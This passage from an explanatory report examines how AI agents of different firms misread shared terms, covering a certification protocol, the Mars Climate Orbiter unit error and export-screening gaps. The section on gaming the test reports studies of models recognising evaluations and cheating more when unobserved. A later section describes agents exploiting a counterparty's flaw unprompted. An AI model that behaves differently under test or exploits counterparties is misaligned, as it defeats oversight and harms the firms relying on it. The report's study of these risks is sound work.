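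Retesting can only remove terms, so the protocol restores them through a procedure called renegotiation. The agent that has given more definite answers about the term counts as more entrenched, and its use becomes the reference. If the other agent adopts that use and the pair then passes a test on new events, the term returns to the core. In the simulation, renegotiation brought the average vocabulary back to 4.0 terms.

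Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation a sketch. It suits agents with a common owner better than firms with opposing interests. A large buyer will usually have more recorded decisions than a small supplier, so renegotiation would tend to favor the buyer's meaning. An agent could also become more entrenched by answering yes or no where it should be neutral. In the approved-vendor example, the meaning of "limit" determines whether the supplier can bill 50,000 or 172,800, so the firms would probably want people to negotiate it. The supplier's agent also can't adopt the buyer's meaning just by agreeing to it, because somebody has to change the order system.

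### Events that separate two readings

The guarantee holds only if the test events resemble those the agents will meet later. The table shows how the two firms in the approved-vendor example would answer "Is this order within the limit of 50,000?" Prices exclude 20% tax.

| Event | Buyer's answer | Supplier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First order of the year, for 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| First order of the year, for 60,000 | No | No |
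| First order of the year, for 48,000 | No, because it costs 57,600 with tax | Yes |
| Order for 30,000, after another for 30,000 that year | No | Yes |

If all 52 events resembled the first two rows, "limit" would pass without a single contradiction. If 2% of the test events resembled the last two rows, a long enough test would still certify the term, because 2% is below the threshold. Yet the firms would give opposite answers for all three orders in the approved-vendor example. The contradiction rate gives a trivial order the same weight as a ruinous one, and it can change completely when a new customer starts ordering regularly.

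The events must also contain enough information. If each event shows only one order and none of the earlier ones, no number of comparisons can reveal that one firm counts by the year.

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) takes a more active approach to the similar problem of translating invented vocabularies whose categories may not match the translator's. Its protocol records a prediction before each test, constructs situations in which rival translations would give different answers, and can withdraw accepted translations. No undetected mistranslations occurred under the conditions tested.

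For the approved vendor, the events in the last two rows would expose the disagreements about tax and about the period. Somebody must first think of the rival readings, but a language model can help by listing possible meanings of "limit". Constructed events are deliberately untypical, so firms can't use them to estimate how often the agents will disagree. Firms would do well to use random events to measure that rate and constructed ones to look for expensive exceptions.

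The answers must also come from the system that decides whether to ship, so the supplier would have to run the events through a copy of its order system instead of asking its language model about them.

### Phrases and groups of firms

Agents may agree on two words separately but disagree about the phrase they form. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "high" and "risk", which can each pass the test even though the agents apply "high-risk" differently. The same could happen with "approved vendor". Firms can test a phrase as a single term, but 100 words can form 9,900 ordered pairs, so firms would have to select the phrases that affect money or permissions.

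A term's meaning can also depend on context. "Sensitive", for example, can mean one thing for medical posts and another for political ones. If only one agent makes this distinction, the term should fail a test that includes enough posts of both kinds.

The protocol also covers only two agents, and certificates don't transfer reliably to a third. Suppose a buyer and a supplier contradict each other on 5% of events, and so do the supplier and its reseller. Even if all three always give definite answers, the buyer and the reseller may contradict each other on as many as 10%. If the supplier is neutral on some events, the other two can contradict each other on those events without contradicting the supplier, so their rate could exceed 10%.

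Testing every pair may not take much more work, though. The ledger stores each agent's answers separately, so ten firms could each have their agent answer questions about the same 59 events once, and software could compare all 45 pairs. The firms would have to agree on who runs the ledger, and each would reveal to the others how it decides borderline cases. A fixed set of events would also let a firm prepare its agent for the test.

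### Can an agent game the test?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that Quine takes a disposition to assent to be a physical state of the speaker, which others can test at least under favorable conditions. The protocol likewise assumes that an agent's answers in the test reflect what it will do afterwards. But an agent could pretend to agree, get the term into the core, and then exploit the difference in how the two agents use it.

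Schoenegger and colleagues thought the models of early 2026 probably could not do this. They argued that an agent would have to recognize the test, work out how its answers affect what it may do later, deceive consistently across many events, and eventually switch back to its real meaning.

The best models of late 2026 often meet the first of these conditions. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of a pre-release test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also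 tell when they are being evaluated. A certification test would be easier to recognize than most, because both firms have to arrange it.

A model may suspect it is being tested without acting differently, and the evidence on behavior is mixed. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

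In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured the effect in six models. Telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. All six models also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. If the same held for certification, the test would reject some terms that the agents use alike in practice, which is inconvenient but safe.

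In a small experiment, by contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on a single task, but they suggest that a model can behave better when told what a test measures. An agent could likewise behave better in a certification test than in daily work, for instance by reading definitions more carefully, without any plan to deceive. Its certificate would then be too favorable.

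None of these studies shows a model feigning agreement about a term and later switching back, so Schoenegger and colleagues may still be right about the full sequence. Their argument is much weaker for firms, because a dishonest supplier doesn't need a model that can plan. The supplier's programmers could write a few lines of code to recognize the test and return the answers the buyer wants.

The paper suggests testing at random times with events the agents have not seen before. A buyer could also base test events on recent orders and send them through the ordinary channel, so that they look like normal business. Comparing how both firms' systems handled real orders would give the agents no separate test to recognize, but it would reveal a mismatch only after the buyer had placed an order. The first few orders should therefore be small and include a second order in the same year.

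## How a misread term causes harm

The two organizations that ran the Mars Climate Orbiter mission used different units for the same numbers, and the spacecraft was lost. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the orbiter and operated it from Denver, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. Before the orbiter launched in December 1998, nobody appears to have run an end-to-end test of the software that reported its thruster firings to its navigators. On 23 September 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars and never made contact again. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

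### Pounds read as newtons

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually built up momentum in the wheels, so the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated each firing's impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to update their estimate of the trajectory.

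A written specification set the format of this file and required impulse in newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote it in pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing with an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds would give the orbiter a push of 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would list the impulse as 10, and the navigation software would read that as 10 newton-seconds, less than a quarter of the actual push.

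Unlike the firms in the approved-vendor example, the two organizations had agreed on a definition. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains that this didn't prevent the error because neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. A test that followed a known thruster firing through to the calculated trajectory would probably have exposed the error.

At first the file had so many format errors, along with wrong data about the orbiter's orientation, that the navigators couldn't use it. They relied on e-mails from the contractor to learn when the thrusters fired and estimated the effects themselves. After months of work, engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, but the impulse was still in pound-force seconds.

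### Warnings that nobody resolved

Within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. The size of the error was harder to determine because the navigators tracked the orbiter by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a plan to flip the orbiter every day to cancel the momentum from sunlight and had not told the navigators.

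JPL's navigators didn't know until long after launch that the orbiter calculated the effect of each thruster firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. NASA concluded that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. The navigators dealt with the discrepancies by e-mail instead of filing formal anomaly reports, so the project never properly tracked them. Knight Capital's staff also received their warnings as e-mails that nobody had to act on.

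As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators' estimates of its closest approach kept falling.

| Estimate or limit | Height above Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the course correction on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Lowest estimate about an hour before the engine burn | 110 km |
| Minimum the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

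The 80 km minimum was a sensible safeguard, but the navigators compared it with estimates based on the misread numbers. An hour before the burn, the orbiter still appeared to have a margin of 30 km. Staff discussed one more maneuver to raise its path, but nobody had prepared or tested it, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it. The mission's engineers found the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, director Edward Stone called it a simple error that JPL had been unable to recognize and correct.

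Two firms doing business with each other would usually be less likely to catch such an error. The orbiter's navigators had several months of data that didn't fit, and they worked on the same project as the people who ran the faulty software. A buyer's agent may complete a purchase in seconds, and the buyer normally has no right to inspect the supplier's code.

### A substation reported as "stable"

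A word can mislead much as a number can. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical power outage in a large city. The agent that manages the grid tells the agent that writes public announcements, "Substation 7 is now stable". The grid agent means the substation is within its technical limits and no longer likely to set off further failures, although it can't yet carry a full load. The announcement agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents they can use power normally. Thousands turn on their appliances at once, which overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout than the first.

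The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often agents make such mistakes, but it does show how a description can be misread as permission. The grid agent was reporting whether the failure would spread, but residents needed to know whether they could turn on the heating. Reporting the load the substation could carry, such as 40% of normal, would have served both purposes, because the announcement agent could then have asked residents to limit their use.

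In the example, the grid operator runs both agents and could give them the same definition of "stable". If it had hired another firm to write the announcements, the operator could have changed only its own agent.

### How both checks pass and nobody does the check

A mismatch over a price or a spending limit usually comes to light when somebody receives a bill. A mismatch over a safety check can stay hidden much longer, because the harm comes from something that nobody did. It can develop in five steps:

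1. A firm writes a safeguard in terms of a status, such as "ship only to approved customers".
2. It relies on another firm to assign that status, and each firm assumes that the other does the check behind it.
3. Both firms' software looks up the status, and both find "approved".
4. Nobody does the check.
5. The goods, data or money change hands, and neither firm can reverse this alone.

Suppose a manufacturer sells thermal cameras abroad through a distributor. The law requires somebody to screen each customer against a list of prohibited buyers before a camera leaves the country.

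| | Distributor | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| What "approved" means | The customer has passed a credit check | The distributor has done every check on the customer |
| Who it thinks screens customers | The manufacturer, because it exports the cameras | The distributor, because it knows the customers |
| Rule in its software | Forward orders only from approved customers | Ship only to approved customers |
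| Screening it does | None | None |

Suppose the firms handle 20,000 orders a year, one in 1,000 comes from a prohibited buyer, and screening catches 90% of those. If one firm screened, about two cameras a year would go to prohibited buyers. Each firm thinks the other is screening, but neither is, so 20 do. If both firms screened independently, it would be about one every five years. But screening every customer twice looks wasteful, so each firm has a reason to leave it to the other.

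Neither firm would soon notice the problem, because the customer has its camera and both firms have their money. An auditor who asked whether every customer was approved would also find no fault. The auditor would discover the gap only by asking each firm for its record of the screening itself.

The firms could avoid this mismatch by exchanging that record instead of a status. The distributor's message would then have to include who screened the customer, against which list and on what date. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that buys a ticket for a flight from the wrong airport when it gets a plain-text request, but stops and asks when it gets a form with the departure airport left blank.

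An empty "screened by" field could stop a camera in the same way, but the distributor's agent might enter its own firm's name because of the credit check. A field for the name of the screening list would make that mistake less likely, because a credit check doesn't use a list.

### Exploiting a known mismatch

A counterparty that discovers a mismatch can profit from it without forging a message or stating anything false. For example, a supplier might learn that a buyer intends its spending limit as a yearly total but its payment system checks each invoice separately. The supplier could then split a large bill into several smaller invoices, each genuine, validly signed and correctly formatted.

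The buyer could go to court, but it might have to prove that the supplier knew what the buyer meant, which is harder if the supplier's agent found the opportunity on its own. Reid and colleagues describe "policy exploitation", in which one agent finds a flaw in another and builds its negotiating strategy around it. An agent may do this without instruction from its principal, and can do it more easily if it is more capable or better informed than its counterparty. Reid and colleagues' evidence for bad-faith bargaining by agents comes from simulations, so it's unclear how common such bargaining is in real trade.

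Security specialists have begun to cover part of this problem. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications, developed with more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The seventh risk is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", which OWASP (2025) illustrates with fake messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) likewise describes this risk as unprotected messages that allow impersonation or injected instructions. Authentication and encryption are the natural defenses against such attacks, but they would not stop the supplier's split invoices.

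Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* broadens the entry to include a lack of "semantic validation" (checks on what a message means). Reid and colleagues likewise interpret OWASP's list as including the risk that a hostile agent could exploit differences in meaning. Before paying an invoice, a buyer that knew of the two readings of "limit" could apply such a check by adding up the supplier's invoices for the year.

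The eighth risk on the list is "Cascading Failures", in which a fault in one agent spreads to others. In another hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reschedules the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. A misread status could spread the same way. If the camera manufacturer passed "approved" on to a freight company and an insurer, four firms would be relying on a screening that nobody had done. Their agreement would also make the status look more reliable than it was.

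OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This reduces the damage from a misread term even when nobody has identified the mismatch. For instance, a camera manufacturer's agent might be able to accept orders but not to release goods for export. A person would then have to release each shipment, which becomes expensive at 20,000 orders a year.

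### The Gradient Institute's framework

Few guides deal specifically with agents from different organizations. The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sorts deployments by how many rules the agents share. One organization may control all the agents, several organizations may agree to common rules such as a marketplace's terms, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules.

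For organizations that share a framework, Reid and colleagues list conditions that make failures more likely, which they call risk factors. Several of these help explain how a misread term causes harm:

- **Semantic divergence:** a meaning mismatch, whether in field names, status flags, units or deadlines.
- **Opacity:** neither organization can inspect the other's agents, and each keeps its own logs.
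- **Irreversibility:** an organization can't take back a commitment or a transfer of data without the other's cooperation, a contractual procedure or a court.

Even ordinary mistakes cost more when a deal can't be reversed. In one example, a company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and later realizes that it meant $10,000. The company lowers the limit, but the agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Everyone agrees on what the limit covers, so this is not a mismatch in meaning. But the seller has accepted the deal in good faith, and the company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

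No one knows how often misread terms lead to failures. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. That category also includes agents that withheld information or drifted away from their task, so the share due to differences in meaning must be smaller. The figure also doesn't show how often such failures occur between firms.

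Organizations can choose from the framework's controls. The table shows who can apply the most relevant ones and what each would not cover.

| Control | Who can apply it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The firms, in their agreement | Terms nobody thought to define, and software that doesn't follow the definitions |
| Enforced message schemas | The operator of the shared system, such as a marketplace | Different meanings within a valid field |
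| Joint evaluation | The firms by agreement, with a test environment from the operator | Cases nobody tests, and changes made after the test |
| Dispute clauses | The firms, in their agreement | Harm to outsiders, and harm that money can't repair |
| Confirmation of terms before a deal | The operator, through both agents | Terms that both sides confirm in the same ambiguous words |
| A waiting period before a deal is final | The operator | Mismatches that nobody notices in time |
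| Human review of important actions | Each firm alone | Mismatches the reviewer can't see from one firm's records |

A shared vocabulary would help the camera firms only if it named the screening and made one of them responsible for it. A definition such as "approved means that the customer has passed all required checks" would leave both firms as confident as before. Even an exact definition needs somebody to verify that the software follows it, as the orbiter's specification shows.

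An operator can impose a schema on every participant without waiting for each pair of firms to negotiate one. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that participants can still interpret the same field differently, as happened when the orbiter's engineers corrected the file's format but not its units.

Joint evaluation is the most promising control for the camera example. The firms could create a fictitious customer whose name is on the prohibited list and send an order through both systems. If the order reached the shipping stage, they would know that nobody was screening. The test takes little effort, and testing every legally required check this way could catch gaps that nobody suspected.

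If a firm can't arrange a joint test, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating plausible counterparties, although they consider the results less reliable. A simulation would be especially likely to miss mismatches in meaning. The manufacturer believes that distributors screen customers, so it would build its simulated distributor to screen them, and the test would pass even if the real distributor doesn't.

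Dispute clauses take effect after something has gone wrong. They can divide the loss between the firms and specify whose reading prevails, which avoids a deadlock when each firm truthfully claims that its agent acted correctly. But they can't recover a camera from a prohibited buyer, and they don't help anyone the buyer harms with it.

Before a deal, each agent could issue a structured statement of the terms for their principals to compare. Each statement should include what the firm is about to do, such as "ship without further screening", so that the distributor's staff can object. A waiting period gives the staff time to read the statements, but it delays every legitimate order.

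A firm can also improve its own records without other firms' agreement. Reid and colleagues recommend logging both each message and what the agent inferred from it. After a loss, the log could show that the manufacturer's agent had taken "approved" to include screening. If every firm signed its part of a shared log, investigators could combine the records. The distributor's signature would commit it to its record that a customer was approved, but wouldn't prove that anyone had checked.

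On the open internet, firms have no shared agreement or operator, so each can use only its own controls. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every counterparty there as potentially hostile, because an agent can't tell a misunderstanding from an attack. A firm can limit which counterparties its agents deal with, how much they risk, and how often they act. A camera manufacturer that followed this advice would screen every customer itself. Some of this screening would repeat what careful distributors already do, but the manufacturer would no longer depend on what a distributor meant by "approved".
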